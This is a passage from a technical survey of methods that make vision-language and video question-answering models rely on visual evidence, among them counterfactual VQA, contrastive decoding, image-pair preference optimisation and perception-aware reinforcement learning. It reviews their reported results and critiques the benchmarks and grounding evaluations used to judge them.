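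|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITHP | 88.5% | 81.3% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| CmIR | 89.6% | 84.4% | 49.8% | 48.5% |

When the correlations change, CmIR's lead grows from 1.1 to 3.1 points on the two-way task and from 2.1 to 7.2 points on the seven-way task. The papers on IGV and EIGV lack this kind of evidence. CmIR also beats three earlier methods for removing biases in sentiment analysis, the best of which scored 82.1% on the shifted two-way task.

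The cause of the advantage is less certain, because CmIR and ITHP differ in more than the objective. Mai and Han removed the parts of CmIR one at a time only on the standard test. The full method scored 89.6% on the two-way task there, compared with 86.7% for CmIR without the invariance term and 85.8% for the same framework without the split. On the shifted test, they varied the weights of the three terms. Reducing the weight of the invariance term hurt performance most, but two-way accuracy stayed at 81% or above in all the settings they tried.

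## How can training make the answer depend on the image?

A model that guesses from the question alone ignores the whole image. To discourage this shortcut, counterfactual objectives compare the model's answer on the original image with its answer when the image is missing, distorted or partly hidden. If the two answers are the same, the image probably made no difference. The first such methods came from work on VQA-CP, where the usual answer to each type of question changes between training and test.

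### Subtracting the effect of the question

Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, start from a causal graph with three routes to the answer. The question $q$ and the image $v$ each affect it directly, and they also affect it through $k$, the knowledge the model gains by combining them. The direct route from the question is the shortcut. Their network has one branch per route, and each branch gives every candidate answer a score. Let $Y(q,v,k)$ be the fused score of one answer, and let a star mark an input the model has not received. Then

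$$\begin{aligned}\text{total effect}&=Y(q,v,k)-Y(q^*,v^*,k^*)\\ \text{natural direct effect}&=Y(q,v^*,k^*)-Y(q^*,v^*,k^*)\\ \text{total indirect effect}&=Y(q,v,k)-Y(q,v^*,k^*)\end{aligned}$$

The total effect is how much an answer's score rises when the model receives both the image and the question. The natural direct effect is how much it rises when only the question branch receives input. The total indirect effect is the total effect minus the natural direct effect, and the model chooses the answer for which this difference is largest.

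In the more accurate version, the fused score is $\log\sigma(z_q+z_v+z_k)$, where the $z$ terms are the scores from the branches and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A missing input contributes a constant $c$, the same for every answer. Suppose a picture shows green bananas, most bananas in the training data were yellow, and $c$ is 0. With invented scores, the effects are:

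| Answer | Question branch | Other two branches together | Total effect | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 2 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Green | 0 | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

An ordinary model picks "yellow", which has the larger total effect. Subtracting the effect of the question changes the answer to "green".

The subtraction happens at test time. During training, cross-entropy losses on the fused score and on the two single-input branches teach the question branch the usual answers. On VQA-CP v2, the method raised one base model's accuracy from 38.5% to 55.1%, but on the standard VQA v2 its accuracy fell from 63.1% to 60.9%. Using only the combined branch at test time, as earlier methods did, gave 48.3% on VQA-CP v2, so the subtraction added about seven points.

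Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.9% to 90.6%. On questions whose answer is neither yes/no nor a number, it rose only from 43.2% to 45.6%. The yes/no result is suspiciously good, since the same method scored 81.1% on yes/no questions in VQA v2, where the usual answers don't change between training and test.

The formula suggests an explanation. If two answers have equal support from the image, the total indirect effect is larger for the one that the question makes less likely. If "brown" scores −2 in the question branch and 1 in the other two, its total indirect effect is 0.81, so it beats "green" even though the image supports it less. A preference for unexpected answers helps on a test set in which the usual answers have changed. But it also works against one of the method's aims, keeping useful context from the question, such as the fact that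 the answer must be a colour.

The method sets inputs to branches of a network, so the effects describe that network and not how the answers in the dataset arose. It also has to assume an output for a missing image, because the network never computes one. When Niu and colleagues replaced the uniform constant with the answer frequencies in the training data, accuracy fell from 55.1% to 38.1%. With a freely learned constant for each answer, it was 27.5%, well below the base model's.

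### Masking objects and words

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, put the comparison into the training data. For a question about the colour of a man's tie, they hide the tie and train the model not to answer "green". Each altered image takes four steps:

1. Select objects whose names resemble the nouns in the question and answer.
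2. Use the gradient of the correct answer's probability to score how much each object contributes to it.
3. Mask the top-scoring objects, taking the fewest that carry more than 65% of the total weight.
4. Show the model only those objects. Any correct answer that it ranks highly from them stops being a correct answer for the masked image.

Altered questions work the same way, with the most influential word outside the opening phrase masked. Since nobody relabels the images by hand, the quality of the new labels depends on the model. If it recognises the tie, it learns that the answer without the tie is "not green". If it can't answer from the selected objects, the altered image keeps its old label even though the evidence may be gone.

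The method raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 52.5% to 59.0% when added to LMH, a model that trains alongside a question-only model and concentrates on what the question-only model can't answer. On VQA v2, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 59.9%. Without a question-only model, the gain on VQA-CP v2 was much smaller, from 39.7% to 41.2%, so masking alone did not overcome the shortcut. Niu and colleagues decline to compare their method directly with this one because generating training examples changes the answer frequencies, which VQA-CP was designed to keep misleading.

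This is an intervention on particular objects in the model's input. Chen and colleagues also report that the most influential object became more relevant to the question and answer, scoring 33.4% against 29.7% for LMH alone. But the score measures the same word similarity that selected the objects for masking, so it is weak evidence that the model found the right ones. A later version, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), also uses the altered examples as negatives in contrastive training, much as EIGV does with altered videos.

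### Learning the shortcut by compression

Both methods require the researcher to know roughly where the shortcut is. Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023), in *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, try to learn the shortcut from data instead. Their causal graph has a hidden confounder that affects both the combined image-and-question features and the answer. They assume that shortcuts are the simplest features that predict the answer, so a representation that can hold very little information should keep the shortcuts and lose the rest.

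Their better method, TE-D, compresses the features $z$ of a biased model into a small vector $z_c$. It trains $z_c$ to predict the answer while minimising the number of bits needed to encode a set of $n$ such vectors, each with $d$ coordinates, to a precision $\epsilon$:

$$R(Z,\epsilon)=\tfrac12\log_2\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}ZZ^{\top}\Big)$$

Varied vectors take more bits to encode. With $\epsilon=1$, two unit vectors in two dimensions take 1 bit if they are at right angles and 0.79 bits if they are identical. The model then answers from the difference $z-z_c$. The other method, ATE-D, compresses the features with an autoencoder, clusters the results, and gives less weight to features that resemble the clusters.

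The compressed vectors seem to capture shortcuts. A classifier that used them predicted only 0.34% of the possible answers, but these answers covered about 67% of the training questions. But removing the shortcuts helped only a little. On VQA-CP, the base model scored 41.2%, ATE-D 42.2%, IRM 42.7% and TE-D 43.4%, while D-VQA, a method designed for this task, reached 52.4%. On GQA-OOD, whose test emphasises rare answers, TE-D raised accuracy from 54.6% to 56.8% without reducing accuracy on ordinary data. Patil and colleagues concede that augmenting or balancing the data works better, though it takes more effort.

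TE-D subtracts one learned vector from another. Although it is named after the total effect, it does not set any input to a new value. The subtraction removes the confounder only if simple features are spurious and complex ones are causal. In a video where the action is easier to recognise than the scenery, it could remove the causal evidence instead.

### Contrasting predictions during decoding

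Generative models have no separate question branch, but developers can run the same model twice with different images. Visual contrastive decoding, which Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, uses the original image $v$ and a copy $v'$ covered in random noise. It aims to reduce object hallucination, where a model mentions things that are not in the picture. For each next token $y$, with $x$ as the text so far, it computes

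$$p(y)=\mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid v,x)-\alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y\mid v',x)\big]$$

One of their pictures contains a black banana, and as they add noise, the model shifts towards "yellow" and "green". Suppose the logits (the token scores that the softmax turns into probabilities) are 2.0 for "yellow" and 1.5 for "black" with the clean image, and 2.5 and 0.5 with the noisy one. With $\alpha=1$, their setting, the new score is twice the clean logit minus the noisy one. This gives 1.5 for "yellow" and 2.5 for "black", so "black" now scores higher.

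Subtraction can promote absurd tokens, so a second rule excludes any token whose probability with the clean image is less than a tenth of the most likely token's.

These methods change decoding, not training. The parameters stay the same, so a model that relies on language habits still does so whenever the developer turns the method off. *ClearSight* (2025) also reports that the second run makes inference much slower and that subtracting the language prior makes the text less coherent.

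Leng and colleagues report F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture. F1 penalises both missed objects and false alarms. But their baseline samples each answer from the model's probabilities, and the method changes more than how the model uses the image. Suppose the model gives "yes" 92% and "no" 8%. The second rule excludes "no", so the model always answers "yes", regardless of the noisy image. Even if the noisy image makes both answers equally likely, the formula doubles the gap between their logits, which turns an 80–20 split into 94–6. Both changes raise accuracy whenever the model's first choice is usually right.

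*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the POPE results highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, attributing the benchmark gains to changed decoding behaviour rather than fewer hallucinations. It recommends comparing contrastive decoding methods with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

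Contrastive decoding intervenes on the image and, unlike Counterfactual VQA, computes the altered prediction instead of assuming it. But noise hides both the banana and the fruit bowl, so we can't tell from the contrast which of them the model used. *Mask What Matters* (2026) aligns the mask with objects to make the contrast more specific.

### Preference pairs that differ only in the image

Developers often tune generative models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. DPO trains the model $\pi_\theta$ so that the preferred response gains more probability, relative to a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, than the rejected one does.

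In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, on preference data with all the images removed. It scored about as well on a hallucination benchmark as it did after DPO with images. The text of the preferred and rejected responses evidently differs in ways that let a model lower its loss without using the image.

Their remedy keeps the question $q$ and the preferred response $y_w$ fixed and varies only the image:

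$$L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\Big)$$

Here $m_w$ is the original image, $m_l$ is a poorer version of it, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference between its two terms. A model that ignores the image can't reduce this loss, because the two terms are always equal. But training could also reduce the loss by making the preferred response less likely with the poorer image, without making it more likely with the original. A separate term, the anchor, therefore discourages training from lowering the probability of the preferred response with the original image. mDPO adds this loss and the anchor to ordinary DPO.

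| Model and training | Responses with hallucinations, MMHalBench | Responses naming absent objects, Object HalBench | Objects in the image that the model mentions, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, 3B | 58% | 43.0% | 75.6% |
| With DPO | 56% | 44.3% | 74.1% |
| With mDPO | 42% | 27.0% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 57% | 54.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 65% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| With mDPO | 54% | 35.7% | 52.4% |

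Hallucinations fell with both models, mostly because of the image pairs. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 27.0% to 40.3% without them, and to 34.3% without the anchor. The last column suggests that some of the improvement came from saying less, since mDPO's responses mention fewer of the objects that are really in the image. About half of Bunny's improvement over DPO in overall MMHalBench score came from questions with a false premise about the image, one of the eight question types. On questions about attributes, it did slightly worse than with DPO.

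The result depended heavily on the choice of poorer image. A random crop of 0–20% of the original gave the 27.0%, while an unrelated image gave 40.7%, presumably because it was too easy to recognise as wrong. But a crop can remove the causal scene, the complement or some of both. If it removes the track, a model that answers "race" because of the track satisfies the loss just as well as one that relies on the runners.

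*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) raises a mathematical objection to losses that pair one response with two images. The reward that DPO compares includes a term that depends on the image and question but not on the response. This term cancels when two responses share an image, but not when the images differ. Image-pair losses omit the difference between the two images' terms, and this omission shifts the decision boundary by an unknown amount for each example.

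Other successors have tried to find better pairs. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) pairs each image with the most similar real one in the dataset, and gives each its own preferred response. This avoids crops and noise, which a model could learn to recognise. *Learning More from Less* (2026) uses altered charts whose correct answer differs from the original's. Such a pair comes closest to the intervention that the causal argument requires, because changing the evidence also changes the right answer. These pairs are easiest to make for charts, where a developer can edit a value and know the new answer.

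### Rewarding a difference between two images

The problem takes another form in reasoning models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the attention scores for text tokens were about 2.5 times those for image tokens on average, and they argue that long chains of reasoning dilute attention to the image further. Developers usually train these models with reinforcement learning methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several responses to a question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. A checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a correct guess scores the same as a correct reading of the image.

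Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, inspected 200 errors from a model trained this way and attributed 67% to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, adds a bonus for responses whose probability changes when a mask covers most of the image. Training maximises

$$J=J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big]-\eta_1H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}]$$

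where $o$ is the response, $I$ the image, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights. The entropy terms $H$ discourage the model from spreading its probability over many tokens.

| Base model and training method | Without PAPO | With PAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 46.8% | 49.3% |

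These are averages over eight benchmarks, one of which counts twice because its vision-centred subset is scored separately. The comparison is good evidence about the objective, since the data and the rewards for correct answers were the same. But the largest gain overstates PAPO's benefit, because training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, collapsed in its later stages without the extra terms. About three fifths of the gain in the second row comes from one counting benchmark, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. Wang and colleagues also count 30.5% fewer perception errors with PAPO.

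The bonus measures how much the full image changes a response's probability. To estimate the KL divergence, PAPO computes $r-\log r-1$, where $r$ is the ratio of the response's probability with the full image to its probability with the masked one. This is 0.31 if the full image doubles the probability and 0.19 if it halves it, so a response can earn the bonus even if the image makes it less likely. The bonus also applies to wrong answers.

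A model can exploit the mask as well. The divergence has no upper limit, so if its weight is too large, training maximises it over everything else. At $\gamma=0.04$, the three-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell to 34.4%. When a larger model collapsed in the same way, its reasoning filled with unrelated words. A completely black image made collapse more likely. Wang and colleagues think it teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. Masking 60–80% of the patches worked best, and masking random patches worked better than masking the salient objects.

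Several papers refine the measurement. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) measures how far each token depends on the image by blocking attention to the image instead of replacing it with a blank one. *PRPO* (2026) argues that PAPO treats all tokens alike although only a few carry visual information, and tries to separate those few from noise.

### From the image to the right region

Suppose two models look at a picture of a race and both give "race" a probability of 0.9. One relies on the runners and the other on the track. With invented numbers, masks would have these effects:

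| Image | Model that uses the runners | Model that uses the track |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Everything masked | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Runners masked | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Track masked | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Masking the whole image doesn't show whether a model relies on the relevant region or on some other part of the image, and neither does withholding the image at test time. Noise, crops and random patches have much the same weakness. Only masking a specific region can distinguish the two, and this requires someone to decide which region matters.

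Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, let the model's attention decide. Inside the attention layers, they find the links from question tokens to image tokens whose weight is more than two standard deviations above the mean. For these links only, they replace the image features $V$ with their average $\bar V$:

$$Z_{\text{cf}}=\big[A\odot(1-M)\big]V+\big[A\odot M\big]\bar V$$

where $A$ holds the attention weights, $M$ is 1 for the selected links and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Training then increases the difference between the predictions from the original and altered features. The reported gains are 1.32% to 2.13% over PAPO. This is an intervention in the strict sense, on a variable inside the network, and it tests whether the model needs what it attends to. Yu and colleagues go further and claim a rigorous causal guarantee that the reasoning rests on valid evidence,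 which does not follow. A model that attends to the track would have the track suppressed, change its prediction and earn the bonus.

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks image regions that annotators have marked and finds the tokens whose predictions change. It then rewards attention to the image at those tokens, provided the final answer is correct. This adds outside knowledge of the right region to training, but it requires annotation.

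*Evidence-RL* (2026) needs only object outlines, which it takes from COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a response $y$ and a region $\Omega$, it replaces the region's visual tokens with the average of their neighbours and measures the fall in log-probability:

$$s(\Omega)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,I)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid q,I_{-\Omega})}$$

Here $I_{-\Omega}$ is the image with the region replaced. The method repeats the measurement for several other regions of the same size, whose falls have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and computes the margin

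$$m=\tanh\!\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{object}})-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The matched regions act as a control for the mask. If the model reacts to any masked patch, all the falls are similar and the margin is near zero. The reward combines the margin with $R_{\text{ans}}$, which is 1 for a correct answer and near 0 for a wrong one:

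$$R=R_{\text{ans}}\cdot\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(m/0.2)\big)+0.1\,m$$

| Fall for the object, compared with the matched regions | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation above their mean | 1.08 | 0.08 |
| Equal to their mean | 0.50 | 0 |
| One standard deviation below their mean | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The paper states that correctness remains the dominant influence. But under this formula, a wrong answer that depends on the outlined object earns more than a correct answer that depends on something else. That makes sense if the object holds the evidence, but the outlines don't come with the questions, and the paper acknowledges that an outline may not contain what a question needs. If the outlined object were the track and the question asked what the runners were doing, training would favour the shortcut.

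GRPO also learns nothing from a group of sampled responses that all earn the same reward, which happened in 79% of groups when the question was whether an object is present. The method removes tokens only after the visual encoder has processed the whole image, so tokens outside the region may still carry information about the region.

Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average over nine benchmarks from 61.2% to 67.1%, compared with 63.8% for a version of PAPO. The largest gain was on FREAK, a test of fine visual detail, where the score rose from 12.2% to 26.4%. But SophiaVL-R1, which rewards sound reasoning and masks no regions, reached 24.2% on the same test, so most of that gain may not require masks. The PAPO version scored higher on CountBench (90.9% against 88.9%) and SpatialEval (64.8% against 63.3%), although looking at the right region should matter most for counting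 and spatial questions.

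## Do the gains come from using the right evidence?

Li had no human labels of the evidence, so answer accuracy was the only way to judge the causal scenes that IGV and EIGV select. The argument is that a model that finds the right scene has better cues and should therefore answer more accurately. But accuracy can also rise for other reasons. Earlier work on images had found that methods for directing a model to the right region improved accuracy just as much when they directed it to the wrong one.

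### Labelling the evidence in videos

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (Xiao, Yao and colleagues, 2023) added such labels to NExT-QA to create NExT-GQA. Thirty annotators marked 10,531 moments when the evidence appears, covering 8,911 questions about 1,557 videos. The average moment lasts about 7 seconds in a 40-second video. The dataset leaves out descriptive questions, because their evidence often lasts the whole video. Only the validation and test sets have labels, so a model has to learn to find the moments from the answers alone, as IGV does.

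A model has to answer the question and name the stretch of video that supports the answer. If $P$ is the stretch it names and $M$ the marked moment, two scores measure the overlap, intersection over prediction (IoP) and intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoP}=\frac{|P\cap M|}{|P|},\qquad \mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|P\cap M|}{|P\cup M|}$$

Suppose the evidence runs from second 10 to second 17 of a 40-second video. A model that selects seconds 12 to 14 has an IoP of 1 and an IoU of 0.29. A model that selects the whole video scores 0.175 on both. IoP is the more relevant score, since a short piece of the evidence may be enough to answer the question. The main measure, grounded accuracy, counts an answer only if it is correct and its IoP is at least 0.5. IGV's training losses permit a model to select the whole video, but a model that does so can't do well on this measure.

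The first three columns below come from Xiao and colleagues, and the last two are calculated from them. Temp[CLIP] encodes video and text separately, FrozenBiLM feeds the video into a fixed language model, and SeViLA selects key frames before it answers. The human figures were measured on a tenth of the test set.

| | Correct | IoP at least 0.5 | Both | Accuracy if grounded | Accuracy if not grounded |
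|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGV | 50.1% | 18.9% | 10.2% | 54% | 49% |
| Temp[CLIP] | 59.4% | 25.5% | 15.2% | 60% | 59% |
| SeViLA | 68.1% | 22.9% | 16.6% | 72% | 67% |
| FrozenBiLM | 69.1% | 22.1% | 15.8% | 71% | 68% |
| Humans | 93.3% | 86.2% | 82.1% | 95% | 81% |

IGV identified the right moment in the video for only about a fifth of the questions it answered correctly, compared with nearly nine tenths for people. The models were also hardly more accurate when they identified the right moment than when they didn't, and for Temp[CLIP], accuracy was practically unrelated to identifying the right moment.

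IGV's average IoP was 21.4%, almost the same as the 21.1% of a random baseline. That baseline has identical IoP and IoU scores, so it presumably selects the whole video every time. IGV's average IoU was lower, at 14.0%, so it does select a part of the video but often chooses badly. Xiao and colleagues may have lowered IGV's scores by converting its key frames into the shortest stretch that contained them all, since two frames at opposite ends of a video would produce a long stretch with a low IoP.

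For Temp[CLIP] and FrozenBiLM, the stretch of video around the peak of the model's attention over time was taken as its evidence. Attention may be a poor guide to what a model used, so a low IoP does not prove that the model used the wrong evidence. Removing the evidence is a better test of whether the model relied on it.

### Removing the marked moment

Xiao and colleagues gave the same two models only frames from inside the marked moment, and then only frames from outside it. They also trained the language part of each model without any video.

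| Input | Temp[CLIP] | FrozenBiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Frames from the whole video | 59.4% | 69.1% |
| Frames from the marked moment only | 59.8% | 68.5% |
| Frames from outside the marked moment only | 59.1% | 68.2% |
| Question and answer options only | 50.3% | 56.7% |

Models scored 9 to 12 points higher with the video than without it, but removing the part marked as evidence lowered their scores by less than one point. The predictions of leading video models also overlapped by 62.5% with those of language models that received no video. The overlap grew when the language models received a single frame, although that frame often came from outside the marked part.

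Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on language shortcuts and irrelevant visual context. For some questions, the models may instead be using real evidence that the annotators didn't mark. The scenery in these videos changes little, so if a child unwraps a present, torn wrapping paper may still be on the floor ten seconds later, and a model could answer from that. Xiao and colleagues also suspect that the image features are too coarse to tell the frames apart. Under any of these explanations, a model can reach the usual accuracy on this dataset without finding the marked moment. A gain of a point or two on NExT-QA, such as those reported for IGV and EIGV, is therefore very weak evidence that a method has found the causal scene.

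### Newer scores on NExT-GQA

Grounded accuracy has since improved, but some of the early gains did not reflect better grounding. *What You Ask is What You Ground* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the moments that a model selects for different questions about the same video. The average overlap (IoU) between two such moments is 21.3% in the human labels, but it was 85.7% for NG+, the method that Xiao and colleagues had proposed for finding moments, and 88.9% for CRA-GQA, which uses causal intervention to remove visual and linguistic confounders. Both methods selected nearly the same moment whatever the question was. CRA-GQA still had a higher grounded accuracy than NG+ (18.8% against 17.5% when both used FrozenBiLM), so even this measure can rise without the model learning which moment goes with which question.

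Seo and colleagues blame the order of processing. These methods encode the video before the question can influence it, then add the question as a single vector among 32 frame vectors and pool them all. Their model, GroundFormer, lets the question alter the frame features before pooling. It reaches a grounded accuracy of 21.5%, and the overlap between its moments falls to 28.2%. But the correlation between its overlaps and the true ones is only 0.12, so it varies its choice of moment without often matching the pattern in the labels. Its answer accuracy is 61.7%, well below the 70.2% of CRA-GQA with FrozenBiLM, so ranking the two methods by answer accuracy would put them in the wrong order for grounding.

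The highest of these scores belongs to a larger model. Wu, Zha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Glimpse*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to pick out objects frame by frame before answering. They used a tree search to generate good sequences of choices, fine-tuned the model on these, and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{ans}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{\text{evid}}(k)$$

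where $R_{\text{ans}}$ rewards a correct answer, $R_{\text{evid}}(k)$ rewards the evidence chosen at step $k$ of $K$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The model answers 77.9% of NExT-GQA questions correctly, with a grounded accuracy of 32.1%. So about 41% of its correct answers are grounded, twice IGV's share but less than half the human one. Wu and colleagues give no grounded accuracy for the original Qwen model, which makes it hard to say how much of the 32.1% their method contributed.

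The experiments on NExT-QA include a useful control. Without any training, choosing objects at random left accuracy at 79.7%, the same as the original model, while choosing the most promising object at each step gave 80.9%. The full method reached 83.3%. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without the search for objects reached 81.4%, so nearly half of the full method's gain did not depend on the search. A stricter control would train the model with rewards for random objects, because random guidance can help during training even if it is useless afterwards.

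### Training on the wrong regions

HINT and SCR, two methods for answering questions about images, both use human annotations of the important image regions. HINT trains a model so that the regions' influence on its answer follows the human ranking of their importance. SCR penalises the model if an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the most influential region supports a wrong answer more strongly than the correct one. Each method raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 by 8 to 10 points, and their designers attributed the gains to better grounding.

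Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the human importance scores inverted, so that irrelevant regions counted as important. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on each pass over the data.

| Regions marked as important | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training data | SCR, training data |
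|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, changing | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The differences between the versions of each method were not statistically significant. The versions trained on relevant regions also agreed with the others about 90% of the time on which questions they got right, so they probably all improved in much the same way.

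Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation. The extra loss makes the model fit the training data less well, so it relies less on the usual answers to each type of question. On VQA-CP, those answers are mostly wrong at test time. On VQA v2, where they stay useful, both methods lowered accuracy, from 64.4% to 61.3%.

To test this explanation, they dropped the regions altogether and added a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether the answer is right or wrong:

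$$L=\mathrm{BCE}(p,a)+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p,0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which treats each candidate answer as a separate yes/no prediction. Here $p$ is the model's score for an answer and $a$ is its correct value. With $\lambda=1$, test accuracy rose to 48.2% when the extra loss was applied to the whole training set, and to 48.9% when it was applied to a fixed 1% of the data. The formula supports their reading. If $m$ is the average correct value for a given image, question and answer, the score that minimises the expected loss is $m/(1+\lambda)$. Applied to all the data with $\lambda=1$, the extra term halves every ideal score, so the ideal predictor still ranks the answers in the same order. The gain must therefore come from how the network fits a finite dataset.

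HINT and SCR were slightly better grounded, by one measure, with the relevant regions than with the other regions, but they were not more accurate. Even with the relevant regions, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

Shrestha and colleagues go too far in expecting a properly grounded model to do better on the training data as well. A model that stops using a correlation that holds in training can lose accuracy there, as the action-only predictor did in the earlier example with an imperfect encoder (80% against 90%). A drop in training accuracy is therefore compatible with real grounding, and is much weaker evidence against it than equal gains from random regions.

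The papers on IGV and EIGV report no comparable control with randomly chosen clips.

### What VQA-CP rewards

The benchmark was part of the problem. Three of the same researchers also worked on *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020), which criticised how the field had used VQA-CP. Answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test set, so a method can do well just by avoiding them. The dataset also has no official validation set, so most researchers had used the test set to choose their settings. These researchers also checked performance on ordinary data by retraining the method on VQA v2, whose answers are more balanced, instead of testing the model trained on VQA-CP.

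Teney, Kafle and colleagues built some deliberately silly methods to show what these practices allow. One ignores the image and guesses answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their frequencies in training. Another always gives an ordinary model's second-ranked answer. A third, closer to published methods, pairs each question with a random image during training and penalises the model for giving the correct answer. The "ordinary data" column uses questions held out from the VQA-CP training set.

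| Method | Ordinary data | VQA-CP test | Test, yes/no | Test, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.7% | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| Inverted random guesses | 24.4% | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% |
| Second choice | 30.9% | 40.6% | 82.4% | 22.3% |
| Random images, moderate weight | 59.3% | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% |
| Random images, high weight | 54.2% | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% |

The "other answers" column excludes yes, no and numbers. Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions. The random-image method with a high weight had the highest overall test score, but it lost 10.5 points on ordinary data. After retraining on VQA v2 it lost only 2.7 points, so most of the loss would not have shown up in the usual check, which is done after retraining.

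Counterfactual VQA also made nearly all of its gain on yes/no questions, so its higher overall score could come merely from avoiding common answers. The criticism also covers Unshuffling, by some of the same researchers, because it uses question types.

The recommended remedy is to test one trained model on both kinds of data and look only at questions whose answer isn't yes, no or a number. On those questions, the random-image method with a moderate weight still gained two points, which Teney, Kafle and colleagues take as a sign of some real improvement.

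### Better tests and better features

Some later benchmarks follow the first recommendation. GQA-CP-large, for instance, rearranges the GQA questions as VQA-CP does, but provides both an ordinary and a shifted test for the same model. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) asked whether a model needs to rely on the relevant objects to succeed on such tests. They measured whether two models' answers relied on those objects across four shifted datasets. Depending on the model and dataset, 64% to 78% of the correctly answered questions were badly grounded. If the tests required grounding, the share would be close to zero. Changing the answer frequencies evidently blocks only some shortcuts.

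Their figures also contain better news for grounding. On GQA-CP-large, the older of the two models had these accuracies:

| Questions | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Well grounded | 77% | 64% |
| Badly grounded | 61% | 39% |

Accuracy was higher when grounding was good, by 25 points under the shift and 16 points without it. On NExT-GQA the difference was only a few points. One likely reason is that Reich and Schultz measured what the answer relied on, while most of the NExT-GQA scores depend on where a model's attention peaked. The association doesn't prove that good grounding caused the higher accuracy, because some questions may be easier both to ground and to answer.

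An earlier paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), had partly defended direct supervision. The models in these experiments receive a list of detected objects instead of the raw image, and for 70% of the GQA training questions the list lacked some of the relevant information. The usual method of marking important objects by their position marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, when only 2.6 were relevant. Methods such as HINT had therefore been training models to rely on evidence that was often missing from the list.

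Reich and Schultz added the missing information to the training features and marked the important objects by content as well as position, but did not change the test features. The table shows accuracy on the shifted test for questions whose evidence the detector had found. VisFIS and AttAlign are two other methods that train a model to rely on marked objects. AttAlign does this by adjusting the model's attention weights directly.

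| Grounding method | Usual training | Corrected training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 62.5% |
| AttAlign | 55.3% | 66.2% |
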